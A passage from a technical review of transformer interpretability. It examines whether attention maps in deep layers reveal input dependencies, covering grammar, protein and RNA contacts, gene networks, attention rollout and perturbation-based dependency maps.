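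"Compress" here means that, in the matrix of all the vectors in a layer, one direction accounts for nearly all of the total squared length. One huge vector is enough to cause this. If the first of 100 vectors is 100 times longer than each of the rest, its direction accounts for at least 99% of the total squared length, even if all the other vectors are at right angles to one another. Compression in this sense is not rank collapse and does not show that the ordinary tokens have become alike.

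The account has exceptions. Bloom 1.7B, which lacks rotary encoding, starts mixing again in its last layers. Gemma 7B starts with long vectors at every position and shortens all except the first. The evidence for the models with 70 billion parameters or more comes from a single prompt. Barbero and colleagues also found that heads in the middle layers of the Llama 3.1 models were more active than the others, which is hard to reconcile with a middle phase of little mixing. The two groups used different thresholds for a sink, 0.8 and 0.3, which may explain part of the disagreement.

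The mixing score also cannot distinguish heads that move information between positions from heads that do not. A head scores close to zero if it attends only to the first position, only to the current token or only to the previous token, although a previous-token head moves a whole vector from one position to the next. A low score therefore shows that attention is concentrated, but the attention pattern is needed to tell whether the head moves anything.

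Even so, the evidence suggests that layers don't all add the same amount of mixing. The figures for BERT, a different type of model, also support this. A token's own share fell by 69 percentage points in the first layer, 16 over the next five and 4 over the last six. In such a model, the second layer is already hard to read, and layer 10 may be not much harder to read than layer 6.

Even a sharp attention pattern near the output doesn't show which input tokens the model is drawing on. A late head may attend only to the previous position, but that position has held a mixture of information from several tokens since the early layers. Attention sinks in the layers between slow further mixing but don't undo it.

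### Keeping all the information does not keep it in place

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a standard text-generating transformer, two different prompts almost surely give different vectors at the last position. "Almost surely" means that the exceptions have probability zero when training starts from random weights. So the model almost surely loses nothing about its input, but the proof doesn't show that it keeps each part of the input where a reader expects it.

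The proof uses the squared distance between the vectors that two prompts produce, as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set that randomly drawn weights have zero probability of falling in. A single choice of weights that gives the two prompts different vectors rules out the first case. If the prompts first differ at position 5, for example, a head that copies position 5 to the end is enough. Nikolaou and colleagues then show that gradient descent does not push the weights into the set where the distance is zero.

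They also searched for collisions, which they defined as two prompts whose vectors are less than 0.000001 apart. They found none at any layer they tested, using 100,000 prompts and about 5 billion comparisons for each model. The smallest distance in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last.

This is consistent with rank collapse, in which differences shrink without reaching zero. It also does not require every part of a transformer to be invertible. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that attention and normalisation can each map different vectors to the same result, so language models are invertible only on inputs that are real text.

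The theorem counts against reading deep attention as a map of inputs. If the last vector identifies the entire prompt, it carries information about every token, but the position is labeled with only one of them. For example, suppose features a and b are each 0 or 1, and a position holds 0.3a + 0.7b. The possible values are 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, so the value determines both features. But a head that gives the position a large weight because its value is 0.7 or more is responding to b, even if the position started out with a.

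To reconstruct prompts in practice, Nikolaou and colleagues used the vectors at all positions. Their algorithm starts at the first position and tries tokens until one reproduces the vector there. It then keeps that token fixed and repeats the search at the next position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2's vectors. Recovery from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

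Two vectors can also differ in a way that is hard to use. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) therefore compares how much a prompt changes a vector with how much the vector varies with the text that follows the prompt. When the variation from the later text is much larger, an observer who doesn't know that text can't read the prompt from the vector, even though changing the prompt would still change the vector.

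## Do deeper attention matrices match known dependencies?

Researchers can check how well attention maps match real dependencies when they already know those dependencies, as with the grammar of a sentence or the contacts in a folded protein. In most of these tests, the middle or late layers match best, though one might expect the first layer to do better if mixing makes deep attention hard to read.

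### Grammar

Linguists often describe a sentence as a tree in which every word except one depends on a parent word. In "She saw the dog", "the" depends on "dog", and "dog", the direct object, depends on "saw". Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, compared such trees with attention in the small version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. They ran 10,000 Wikipedia sentences through the model, found the dependencies with an automatic parser, and computed the share of attention that connects a word with its parent or child. They left out attention to the first token, which made up 57% of the total.

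The share was highest in the middle layers. Vig and Belinkov suggest that the early layers score low because many of their heads attend by position, regardless of the words. One first-layer head, with a share of 0.04, attends mainly to the current token, and another, with a share of 0.10, spreads its weight almost evenly. The last layers attend over longer distances, but a word and its parent are only 3.89 tokens apart on average. Several heads in these layers also pick out specific patterns instead of general grammatical relations.

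Yet the head with the highest share, 0.42, also attends by position. This head, in the fifth layer, attends to the previous token. In this corpus, 42% of neighbouring token pairs are parent and child, so a head that always attended to the previous token, whatever the words were, would get the same score. A head's match with grammar is evidence that it responds to grammar only if it scores higher than a simple rule about position.

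*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) makes this comparison for the 144 heads of a 12-layer BERT, using *Wall Street Journal* sentences with annotated grammar as the reference. For each word, the head's prediction is the other word with the largest attention weight. The baseline always picks the word at a fixed distance, such as the next word, using the distance that works best for each relation.

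| Relation | Layer of the best head | Accuracy of the head (%) | Accuracy of the baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article and noun | 8 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object and verb | 8 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary and verb | 4 | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Preposition and its object | 9 | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Subject and verb | 8 | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Noun modifying a noun | 4 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations together | 7 | 34.5 | 26.3 |

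For all 14 relations that Clark and colleagues list, the best head is between layers 4 and 9. Some first-layer heads, by contrast, attend so broadly that no word gets more than about 10% of the weight. When a pronoun or noun phrase refers back to something, a head in layer 5 picks a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 69% for a system of hand-written rules.

No single head covers all of grammar, as the last row shows. Clark and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier to find each word's parent from the attention weights of all the heads, and it was right for 61% of words. A classifier that used word vectors and distances but no attention reached 58%, and one that combined word vectors with attention reached 77%. When they repeated the combined test on a BERT with trained embeddings but random weights everywhere else, accuracy was only 30%. The attention maps therefore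 contain a good deal of grammatical information that BERT learned in training, but extracting it took both annotated sentences and information about the words.

### Why context can improve the match

The first layer does poorly on grammar because its score for a pair of words depends only on the two words and their positions. The direct object of "saw" is "dog" in "She saw the dog" but "owner" in "She saw the dog's owner". Since "saw" and "dog" are in the same positions in both sentences, their first-layer score is the same, even though "dog" is the object in only one of them.

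After a layer of mixing, the vector at "dog" in BERT can also encode that "'s" comes next. A later head can use this to skip "dog" and attend to "owner", so in this case mixing makes the attention map more accurate.

The attention map still lines up with the words because residual connections help each position keep its own token. Brunner and colleagues could usually recover that token even from BERT's last layer. A deep head can therefore use context to attend to the right position, and the right word is usually still there.

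So attention weights can match a known relation better in deeper layers, even as each weight depends on more inputs. This match helps with parsing a sentence, but it doesn't show which inputs produced a particular weight. For example, the large weight from "saw" to "owner" may depend on "'s", which has no large entry of its own in that row.

Felhi (2023), in *Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention*, studies a model that compresses a sentence into a few vectors, each of which collects information from the words through two layers of attention. Felhi measured how often each vector's largest weight fell on the subject, the verb, the direct object or the object of a preposition. The first layer's heatmap was the sparsest and linked vectors to grammatical roles most clearly. Felhi takes this as support for the view that transformers process syntax mainly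 in early layers.

This first layer, however, reads the output of an encoder with self-attention rather than raw words. The two layers differ in their queries. The first layer's queries come from learned vectors that are the same for every sentence, while the second layer's also contain what the first layer collected. The first layer's clearer map is therefore consistent with the idea that mixed queries blur attention, but the evidence is thin because Felhi compared the heatmaps by eye, on short sentences with very regular structure.

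### Protein contacts

The pattern is stronger in proteins. Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020), in *BERTology Meets Biology*, examined five protein transformers with 12 or 30 layers, all trained on amino acid sequences alone. The researchers used 5,000 sequences with known structures and treated two amino acids as in contact if they were within 8 ångströms of each other in the folded protein but at least six positions apart in the chain. For each head, they counted how many attention weights above 0.3 connected amino acids in contact.

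Contacts made up 44.5% to 63.2% of the strong weights in each model's best head, but only 1.3% of all pairs. The best-matching heads were in the deepest layers. TapeBert's best head, for example, was in the last of its 12 layers. The researchers also trained classifiers to predict contacts from each of TapeBert's layers. Its vectors accumulated information about contacts gradually over many layers, but its attention weights contained this information mainly in the last one or two.

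Bhattacharya and colleagues, by contrast, found contacts with a single layer of factored attention. But they trained each model on only one family of aligned sequences, so site 57 was at the same place in the structure in every sequence. TapeBert was trained on 31 million unaligned sequences from many families. The same two amino acids can occupy positions 57 and 157 in one protein where those sites touch and in another where they don't, and the first-layer score is the same in both cases. Only later layers can compute scores that depend on the rest of the sequence.

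Some deep heads respond to a property of one site instead of a relation between two. A head in layer 11 of TapeBert places 64% of its strong weights on sites that the cell chemically modifies after making the protein, although only 0.8% of sites are modified this way. The same head places 49% on binding sites, where the protein attaches to other molecules. Vig and colleagues think binding sites help the model identify the type of protein. On an attention map, such a site would receive weight from many positions and look like a hub on which they all depend. Boutorh and colleagues drew this kind of conclusion about hubs of mutations in their tuberculosis network.

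### Choosing the heads

These results describe the best heads, which the researchers found by comparing every head with the known structures. Rao, Meier and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners*, measured how much help from known structures is needed. They used ESM-1b, a protein transformer with 650 million parameters. They made each attention map symmetric and corrected it for sites that score high with every other site, which should remove many false hubs. They then fitted a logistic regression to learn how much weight to give each head in each layer, with a penalty that favours using few heads.

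They tested the method on 14,842 proteins and compared it with Gremlin, a program that fits a Potts model to an alignment. The table gives the share of the L strongest predictions that are true contacts, where L is the length of the protein, counting only pairs of sites at least 24 positions apart.

| Method | True contacts (%) |
|---|---|
| Gremlin, given only sequences from ESM-1b's training data | 31.3 |
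| Gremlin, given larger alignments | 39.3 |
| ESM-1b, best single head | 29.3 |
| ESM-1b, average of the best 5 heads | 35.0 |
| ESM-1b, average of the best 10 heads | 38.5 |
| ESM-1b, regression trained on 1 protein | 39.2 |
| ESM-1b, regression trained on 20 proteins | 41.1 |

A regression trained on a single protein with a known structure nearly matched Gremlin with its larger alignments. One protein is too little data to teach a regression how proteins fold, so ESM-1b must have learned the contacts from the sequences. The known structure helps identify which attention heads contain them. Known structures are easy to get for proteins, but a researcher looking for unknown dependencies in a new kind of data may have no examples to help choose the heads.

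Deeper models also scored higher. With the same method, versions of the older ESM-1 with 6, 12 and 34 layers scored 13.2%, 23.7% and 34.7%. Models with more layers usually have more parameters too, so the gain may not be due to depth alone.

### Gene networks

Kendiukhov's single-cell evaluation lets us compare two kinds of relation within one model, Geneformer, which has 18 layers numbered 0 to 17. The attention maps came from 2,000 leukaemia cells. One reference was STRING, a database of protein interactions, which supplied 2,747 pairs. The other was TRRUST, a database of regulator genes and the genes they control, which supplied 175 pairs. The table shows the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

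| Source of the scores | Protein interactions | Gene regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 0.640 | 0.558 |
| Layer 1 | 0.517 | 0.691 |
| Layer 4 | 0.546 | 0.686 |
| Layer 8 | 0.530 | 0.631 |
| Layer 13 | 0.574 | 0.708 |
| Layer 15 | 0.525 | 0.750 |
| Layer 17 | 0.485 | 0.664 |
| Plain correlation | 0.562 | 0.649 |

Protein interactions match the first layer best, while regulation matches layer 15 best. Much of the change happens between layers 0 and 1, and neither column rises or falls steadily after that. One possible explanation for the difference is that whether two proteins can bind depends little on the state of the cell, so a first layer can store much of this knowledge as a fixed table of gene pairs. Whether one gene controls another depends more on what else is active, which only later layers can take into account.

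Predicting the results of an experiment is a stronger test than matching a database. In the gene-silencing test on leukaemia cells, late layers again did best, with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.74, compared with 0.47 to 0.64 for early layers. Even the best layer scored below the single-gene statistics, which reached 0.81 to 0.88, and adding attention to those statistics did not improve their predictions.

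The best layer also differed between cell types. Layer 15 was best in leukaemia cells, but in retinal cells layer 6 scored 0.776 and layer 15 scored 0.748. In experiments that activated genes instead of silencing them, attention scored 0.55 and plain correlation scored 0.65.

Results with a second model, scGPT, show that the choice of measure also matters. Kendiukhov compared its attention maps with TRRUST while increasing the number of kidney cells from 200 to 1,000. Agreement among the top-ranked pairs got worse in all nine runs, even though the AUROC, which covers the whole ranking, improved. People who draw a network usually keep only the strongest links, so the decline among the top-ranked pairs is the relevant result for them.

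### A match does not show that the model uses the relation

A head can match a known relation without contributing much to the model's output. Clark and colleagues accept this, but they wanted to find out what BERT had learned. They consider a head that tracks grammar an important finding even if the model doesn't always use it for a given task. Vig and colleagues likewise describe their protein analysis as purely associative.

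To test whether Geneformer relies on the attention heads that best match TRRUST, Kendiukhov ranked its 324 heads by that match and switched off the top ones. If these heads carried the regulatory signal, attention should have become worse at predicting the results of the silencing experiments. Switching off the top 50 heads changed the AUROC from 0.704 to 0.701, which could easily be chance. Switching off 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, a small but statistically clear drop. Replacing the top heads' attention with equal weights also had no effect. Kendiukhov concludes that the signal is spread over the network and that the "regulatory" heads have no special causal role.

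This test may be weaker than it looks. The baseline of 0.704 is the score Kendiukhov reports for layer 13. If the scores after each removal also came from layer 13, changes to later layers could not have affected them, which would explain why switching off every head in layer 14 left the score at exactly the baseline. Some of the top-ranked heads may also be in layers after 13, since the average match with TRRUST was highest in layers 15 and 16, whereas random heads would be spread over all layers. The result still does not support the idea that regulatory heads matter, but it is less decisive than a test on the model's final output would be.

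### Inferring causes from the last layer

Rohekar and colleagues argue that the last attention matrix contains enough information to narrow the causal graph of the inputs down to a set of graphs that the data can't distinguish.

They start from a linear structural equation model, X = GX + ΛU. The vector X lists the variables, G holds the direct effects between them, and U contains independent outside influences scaled by Λ. Solving for X gives

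X = (I − G)⁻¹ΛU.

The matrix (I − G)⁻¹ adds up the effects along all directed paths. If the effects of X on Y and of Y on Z are both 0.8, the entry from X to Z is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

An attention head computes Z = AV, where Z now stands for the head's output. Rohekar and colleagues treat A as the counterpart of (I − G)⁻¹Λ and each column of V as a set of outside influences. If the values at different positions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the covariance between the outputs is

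C = AAᵀ.

The method divides each entry C_ij by √(C_ii C_jj) to turn the covariances into correlations, and computes partial correlations from these. An established algorithm then removes the link between two positions if they are independent when some set of other positions is held fixed.

For example, suppose positions 1 and 2 each give weight 0.2 to themselves and 0.8 to position 3, while position 3 attends only to itself. Positions 1 and 2 give each other no weight, but their rows are similar, so their correlation is 0.64 / 0.68 = 0.94. Each has a correlation of 0.97 with position 3. Holding position 3 fixed reduces the correlation between 1 and 2 to zero, so the algorithm treats them as related only through position 3.

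Rohekar and colleagues prove that the true graph is among those the method returns, under several assumptions:

- A causal graph generated each input sequence, and all its independences follow from its structure.
- The relations are linear with Gaussian noise.
- Each output vector uniquely represents the input at its own position. They argue that training a model to fill in hidden tokens satisfies this.
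- The covariance of the values is the identity matrix, meaning that the values are uncorrelated across positions and have equal variance.

Mixing makes the last two assumptions harder to defend. Brunner and colleagues' results partly support the third, but a vector that identifies its own token can still hold a lot of information about other tokens. In that case, the values entering the last layer will generally be correlated across positions, and AAᵀ will leave out dependencies that earlier layers created. Rohekar and colleagues treat the earlier layers as estimating context, which they assign to the outside influences. They justify the identity matrix with the central limit theorem and the independence of the value matrix's columns, but neither implies that the vectors at different positions are independent.

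Softmax weights are always positive, so every entry of AAᵀ is positive too. No two positions can be negatively correlated or exactly uncorrelated, so the algorithm has to treat small correlations as zero. Also, any full-rank covariance matrix fits a linear structural equation model for any ordering of the variables, so a match is no evidence that the causal model is right.

Rohekar and colleagues' experiments tested the method as a way to explain predictions. On film reviews, they used the graph to search for the smallest set of words whose removal changes BERT's classification. For reviews of 60 tokens, the sets averaged 3.5 words, compared with 13.1 for a search that followed the attention weights directly and 6.4 for an improved version of that search. In one negative review, both attention-based searches found "bad" plus an irrelevant word, "pizza" or "cinema", while the graph-based search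 found "bad" and "but". With a film recommender, the graph-based search produced a smaller set than plain attention in about 25% of cases and a larger one in about 10%.

Smaller explanations suggest that partial correlations remove some of the indirect links in the attention matrix. They don't establish that the remaining links are causal, because neither reviews nor viewing histories come with a known causal graph. Rohekar and colleagues did not test the method on artificial sequences generated from a known graph, like those of Nichani and colleagues, which would have let them identify every wrong link.

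## Can dependencies between inputs be recovered from a deep model by other means?

In a deep layer, each position already mixes information from several inputs, so that layer's attention matrix alone can't provide a map of dependencies between inputs. One approach is to multiply the attention matrices of all layers into a single map. Another is to change one input and measure how the model's prediction at another position responds, without looking at the attention matrices.

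### Multiplying the layers together

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced a method called attention rollout. It first averages the heads of each layer ℓ into one matrix A_ℓ. With the residual connection, a layer's output is (I + A_ℓ) times its input if the values pass vectors on unchanged. Halving this matrix makes its rows sum to 1 again. For L layers, the rollout matrix is the product

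R = ½(I + A_L) · … · ½(I + A_2) · ½(I + A_1).

Entry R_ij is the sum of the contributions of all routes from input feature j to position i, where each route contributes the product of the weights along it. The table shows a two-layer example with three positions, after averaging with the identity and rounding the smallest weights to zero.

| Row | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.48, 0.30, 0.22 |
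| Position 2 | 0, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.16, 0.50, 0.34 |
| Position 3 | 0.1, 0, 0.9 | 0, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.08, 0.12, 0.80 |

In layer 2, position 1 gives no weight to position 3, but feature 3 still reaches position 1 by two routes. One goes through position 1 itself (0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06) and the other through position 2 (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16), for a total of 0.22.

Abnar and Zuidema's second method, attention flow, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes. A route carries only as much as its narrowest pipe allows, and routes that share a pipe also share its capacity. The method then computes the largest possible flow between a deep position and each input. For position 1 in the example, this gives 0.6 for feature 1 and 0.5 for each of the other two, so the differences are less sharp than with rollout. Flow is also slow to compute, because the time grows with the fourth power of the input length.

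They tested both methods on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural, as after "the key to the cabinets". They replaced one token at a time with a marker for an unknown word and ranked the tokens by how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They then compared this ranking with the attention row of the position that feeds the classifier. The table gives the average rank correlation over 2,000 sentences.

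| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout up to that layer | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow up to that layer | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Both methods greatly improved on raw attention in the deep layers, but their final maps were hardly better than the raw weights of the first layer. For a DistilBERT model (a smaller version of BERT) trained to classify film reviews, no method had a correlation with gradients above 0.14.

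In text generators, rollout is also biased toward early tokens. Each position can't draw on later ones, so early tokens have more routes to the output. Abnar and Zuidema advise correcting for this. Attention sinks should make this bias worse, because rollout treats attention to the first position as if it carried content.

### Including the rest of the layer

Rollout assumes that the residual connection contributes half of the vector at every position and that all value vectors have the same length. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) questioned the first assumption in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*. When they included the residual connection and layer normalisation in their analysis, they found that attention between tokens affected the vectors less than earlier work had assumed.

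In *GlobEnc*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) built such corrections into rollout. They replaced each attention weight with the length of the vector that one position contributes to another. They added the residual vector to each position's contribution to itself, applied both of the layer's normalisations, and multiplied the resulting matrices across layers. They left out the feed-forward network because it is nonlinear.

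The table shows how well each version agreed with a gradient-based measure of token importance in BERT, again as a rank correlation.

| Version of rollout | Film reviews | Sentence pairs | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, residual share of one half | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured residual share | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vector lengths, residual share of one half | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
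| Vector lengths, actual residual vector | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, with the first normalisation only | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same, with both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Vector lengths and the residual connection account for most of the gain. Including only the first normalisation gives a much worse result than ignoring both. Modarressi and colleagues suspect this is because a few extreme scale factors in one normalisation partly cancel those in the other. Multiplying the layers' matrices together also matters. On film reviews, the last layer's corrected matrix reached only 0.41 on its own.

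Lengths ignore direction, however. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) introduces ALTI, which instead measures how close each contribution is to the sum of all contributions. Suppose two tokens contribute (3, 2) and (1, −2), which sum to (4, 0). By length, the second token supplies 38% of the total. ALTI measures distance by adding the absolute differences in each coordinate. The second contribution is 5 units from the sum, farther than the zero vector, which is 4 units away, so ALTI gives the second token no credit and the first token all of it.

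They tested the methods by removing the tokens that each one ranked highest and measuring how much the probability of BERT's prediction fell, averaged over several cut-offs. On short film reviews, the drop was 0.07 for plain rollout, 0.17 for GlobEnc, 0.22 for the best gradient method and 0.32 for ALTI. Although GlobEnc agreed closely with gradients, it was worse on this test than ALTI and the best gradient method at finding the tokens whose removal most affected the prediction.

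These tests use only one row of the map, usually the row for the position that feeds the classifier. They show which tokens matter to a prediction, but a map of dependencies needs every row to be right. The methods also hold the attention weights fixed, so they do not show which inputs made a weight large.

### Why the rows of a deep rollout become alike

Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, identified a problem with the rows themselves. They measured how much the rows differ with the Dobrushin coefficient,

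κ(R) = 1 − min over i and k of Σ_j min(R_ij, R_kj).

The sum is the overlap between rows i and k. It is 1 for identical rows and 0 for rows that share no weight, so κ is 0 when all rows are the same and 1 when some pair shares no weight. In the two-layer example, rows 1 and 3 have the smallest overlap, 0.08 + 0.12 + 0.22 = 0.42, so κ = 1 − 0.42 = 0.58.

Let v be the average of the n rows. Biccari and colleagues use classical results on such matrices to show that the absolute differences between the entries of any row and those of v sum to at most 2κ(n − 1)/n. The bound holds because row i minus v is the average of row i's differences from all n rows. One of these differences is zero, since it compares row i with itself, and the absolute values of the entries in each of the others sum to at most 2κ.

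When κ is small, every row is therefore nearly equal to v. Repeating the two example layers five times, to make ten layers, gives these rows:

| Row | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Position 2 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Position 3 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.61 |

Feature 3 now appears to be the main source for every position, including position 1, which gives position 3 a weight of at most 0.1 in every layer. The column sums still show which features spread most, but the map no longer shows which feature depends on which.

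The coefficient of a product is at most the product of the coefficients. In the example, each layer has κ = 0.8, so two layers together have at most 0.64. Softmax weights are positive, so every layer's coefficient is below 1. As Biccari and colleagues point out, this alone does not prove that κ goes to zero with depth, because the coefficients of later layers could approach 1.

They therefore measured it in transformers with 3 to 20 layers, trained to predict people's age from 72 variables, mostly blood measurements, with one position per variable. They averaged the rollout matrices over the test samples. For comparison, the last column gives the calculated value of κ if every position drew equally on all positions, which is exactly ½ to the power of the number of layers.

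| Layers | Measured κ | κ with uniform attention |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| 11 | 0.00076 | 0.00049 |
| 20 | 0.0000015 | 0.00000095 |

At 20 layers, the rows for albumin and glucose are practically identical. The models explained 69–70% of the variation in age at every depth tested.

The measured values fall almost as fast as those for uniform attention, so most of what still separates the rows is the identity matrix in the rollout formula, whose share halves with each layer. The speed of the collapse therefore depends partly on the formula. If the residual connection kept 80% of each position instead of half, κ for uniform attention would be about 0.01 after 20 layers. The model's own vectors may still differ after the rollout has collapsed, because residual connections help keep them distinct and rollout represents those connections only by a fixed share.

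Biccari and colleagues also ranked the variables by their column sums and compared the ranking with an approximation to SHAP, a standard method that divides a prediction among the input features. The two top-six lists shared between three and nearly five variables on average, depending on depth, whereas two random lists would share an average of half a variable. Over all 72 variables, however, the rankings were almost uncorrelated. Rollout may find some of the most influential variables, but its ranking of the rest has little to do with their estimated effect on the prediction. Biccari and colleagues therefore use rollout to describe how attention spreads, not to explain what the model predicts.

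### Changing one input and measuring the effect on another position

A model trained to fill in hidden symbols gives a probability for every possible symbol at every position. One can therefore test for a dependency directly by changing the symbol at position i and checking whether the prediction at position j changes. This test covers the whole network, including the feed-forward layers and the effect of inputs on attention weights.

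Tomaz da Silva, Karollus and colleagues (2025), in *Nucleotide dependency analysis of genomic language models detects functional elements*, did this for models trained to predict the letters A, C, G and T of DNA or the corresponding letters of RNA. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the original sequence through the model and record the probability of each letter at each position.
2. Replace the letter at position i with one of the three alternatives and run the model again.
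3. At position j, compute the odds of each letter before and after the change, and take the absolute value of log₂ of their ratio.
4. Do this for all three replacements and all four letters at j, and keep the largest of the 12 numbers as the dependency of j on i.

For example, suppose the probability of an A at position j falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The odds fall from 9 to 1/9, a factor of 81, so the dependency is log₂ 81 ≈ 6.3.

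The Potts model helps explain why changing one input and measuring how the prediction at another site shifts can reveal dependencies at any depth. In the model's conditional distribution, changing the colour at site j from b to b′ shifts the score of colour α at site i by βJ_ij(U_αb′ − U_αb). The shift is zero whenever J_ij is zero, even if the two sites correlate through a third, because the third site's colour is held fixed. A deep model that had learned this distribution perfectly would produce the same shifts, however its layers computed them.

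RNA provides a good test because an RNA molecule folds back on itself and its letters pair up in known ways. Tomaz da Silva and colleagues scored each pair of positions by the larger of its two dependencies, one in each direction. These scores identified the paired letters in 172 yeast transfer RNAs almost perfectly. With RiNALMo, a language model trained on 36 million RNA sequences, the AUROC was typically above 0.9 for most RNA families, although the model had been trained without any structures.

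Programs designed to predict these standard pairs still did better. But the maps also captured contacts that such programs tend to miss, including unusual pairings and other contacts in the three-dimensional fold. The AUROC for these was 0.80, compared with 0.64 for a version of RiNALMo trained on known structures. In the bacterium *E. coli*, the maps led to four previously unreported RNA structures, which chemical experiments supported.

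To extract contacts from a protein model's attention, Rao and colleagues had to choose among hundreds of heads, using at least one known structure as a guide. A perturbation map doesn't require choosing heads. *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* applies this approach to ESM-2 with a method called the categorical Jacobian. The method records how each amino acid at each site affects the model's scores for all amino acids at the other sites. With A possible amino acids, each pair of sites gets an A × A table with the same form as a coupling table in a Potts model. The aim is to extract couplings from the model without training anything on known contacts.

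The categorical Jacobian works better on some models than on others. *Detecting and quantifying overparametrization in RNA language models with REDIAL* reports that the method is noisy on RNA models, and that perturbing the embeddings instead of the letters gives a clearer signal.

### The model's dependencies and the data's

In Pearl's terms, making a perturbation map involves setting an input instead of observing it, so the map supports causal conclusions about the model. How well it reflects dependencies in the genome depends on what the model has learned. Tomaz da Silva and colleagues compared several models on 266 human transfer RNAs. Models trained only on human DNA showed hardly any of the folded structure, while models trained on many species recovered at least part of it, even when their training data included no human DNA. An empty area in a map may therefore mean only that the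 model has missed a dependency.

Strong entries can also mislead. When the researchers inserted two copies of a random stretch into a shuffled sequence, the map linked each letter to its copy, although the two stretches had no biological relation. This resembles induction head behaviour. Some models process DNA in blocks of six letters, which produces six-by-six squares along the diagonal that look like functional elements. In models that predict each letter from the earlier ones, changing a letter can affect only the predictions at later positions, so the researchers also ran the model on the opposite strand to fill in the other half of the map.

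Researchers have begun to use the maps to explain individual predictions. In *Predicting genome-wide functional constraints with GPN-Star*, Ye, Benegas and colleagues (2026) examined disease-related mutations that their model correctly rated as harmful but standard measures of evolutionary conservation rated as neutral. The maps showed that the mutations were in functional elements whose letters depend on one another.

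### Cost, unnatural inputs and higher-order terms

Attention matrices come from a single run of the model, but a dependency map of n letters takes 3n + 1 runs, or 3,001 for 1,000 letters. For a protein with 200 sites, replacing every amino acid with each of the 19 others takes 3,801 runs. Gradients avoid the repeated runs but can also be slow. On 256 short film reviews, Modarressi and colleagues needed about two hours to compute a variant of Hidden Token Attribution and five seconds to compute all their attention-based maps.

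The changed inputs may also be unlike anything in the training data. In a table of blood tests, lowering total cholesterol alone can create a patient whose LDL cholesterol is higher than the total. A model's response to such a patient is little evidence about real ones. One could instead replace the input with the mask symbol, which the model was trained with, rather than with another value. Tomaz da Silva and colleagues tried both masking and gradients, but each predicted RNA contacts less well than substituting other values did.

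A map made by changing one input at a time cannot show whether inputs act together. Suppose the log-odds of a prediction are x_1x_2, where each input is +1 or −1, and both are currently +1. Changing either input lowers the log-odds from 1 to −1. If the log-odds were x_1 + x_2 instead, changing either input would lower them from 2 to 0. The map shows a drop of 2 for each input in both cases, although only the product contains an interaction.

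Redundant inputs can disappear from the map. If a prediction needs only one of two copies of a signal, changing either copy alone has no effect. Tomaz da Silva and colleagues saw a milder form of this in long runs of the same letter, where one mutation has little effect because the rest of the run is still there.

Even so, a perturbation map can reveal more than a pairwise model. In the example of three coin tosses, where the third is heads exactly when the first two differ, factored attention finds no dependencies. If a model had learned the rule, changing either of the first two tosses would reverse its prediction for the third. The map would therefore show both links, but not that the third toss depends on the first two jointly.

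Changing two inputs at once can distinguish these cases. With the product, the second change brings the log-odds back to 1, while with the sum it lowers them to −2. But 1,000 letters form 499,500 pairs, and there are nine ways to change both letters in a pair, so a complete search would take about 4.5 million runs for one sequence. Changing three letters at a time would take about 4.5 billion runs.

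## Do low-dimensional embeddings make attention sparse, and does that keep it readable?

Mixing would do less harm if attention were sparse, with each position giving nearly all its weight to a few others. A small embedding dimension d doesn't mathematically guarantee this, though a head with only 12 numbers per position can't represent every relation and so may have to pick out the important ones. Sparse attention, in turn, isn't mathematically guaranteed to keep the deeper matrices readable as maps of input features. Few experiments address either claim.

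### Sparsity comes from gaps between scores

The embedding dimension limits the rank of the score table, but sparsity depends on the gaps between the scores within a row.

Suppose a sequence has 1,164 positions, as in a model of yeast genetics described below, and one position scores g higher than the other 1,163, which all tie. Its attention weight is e^g / (e^g + 1,163). For a weight of 90%, e^g must be 9 × 1,163, so g must be ln(10,467), or about 9.3. The embedding dimension doesn't appear in this calculation.

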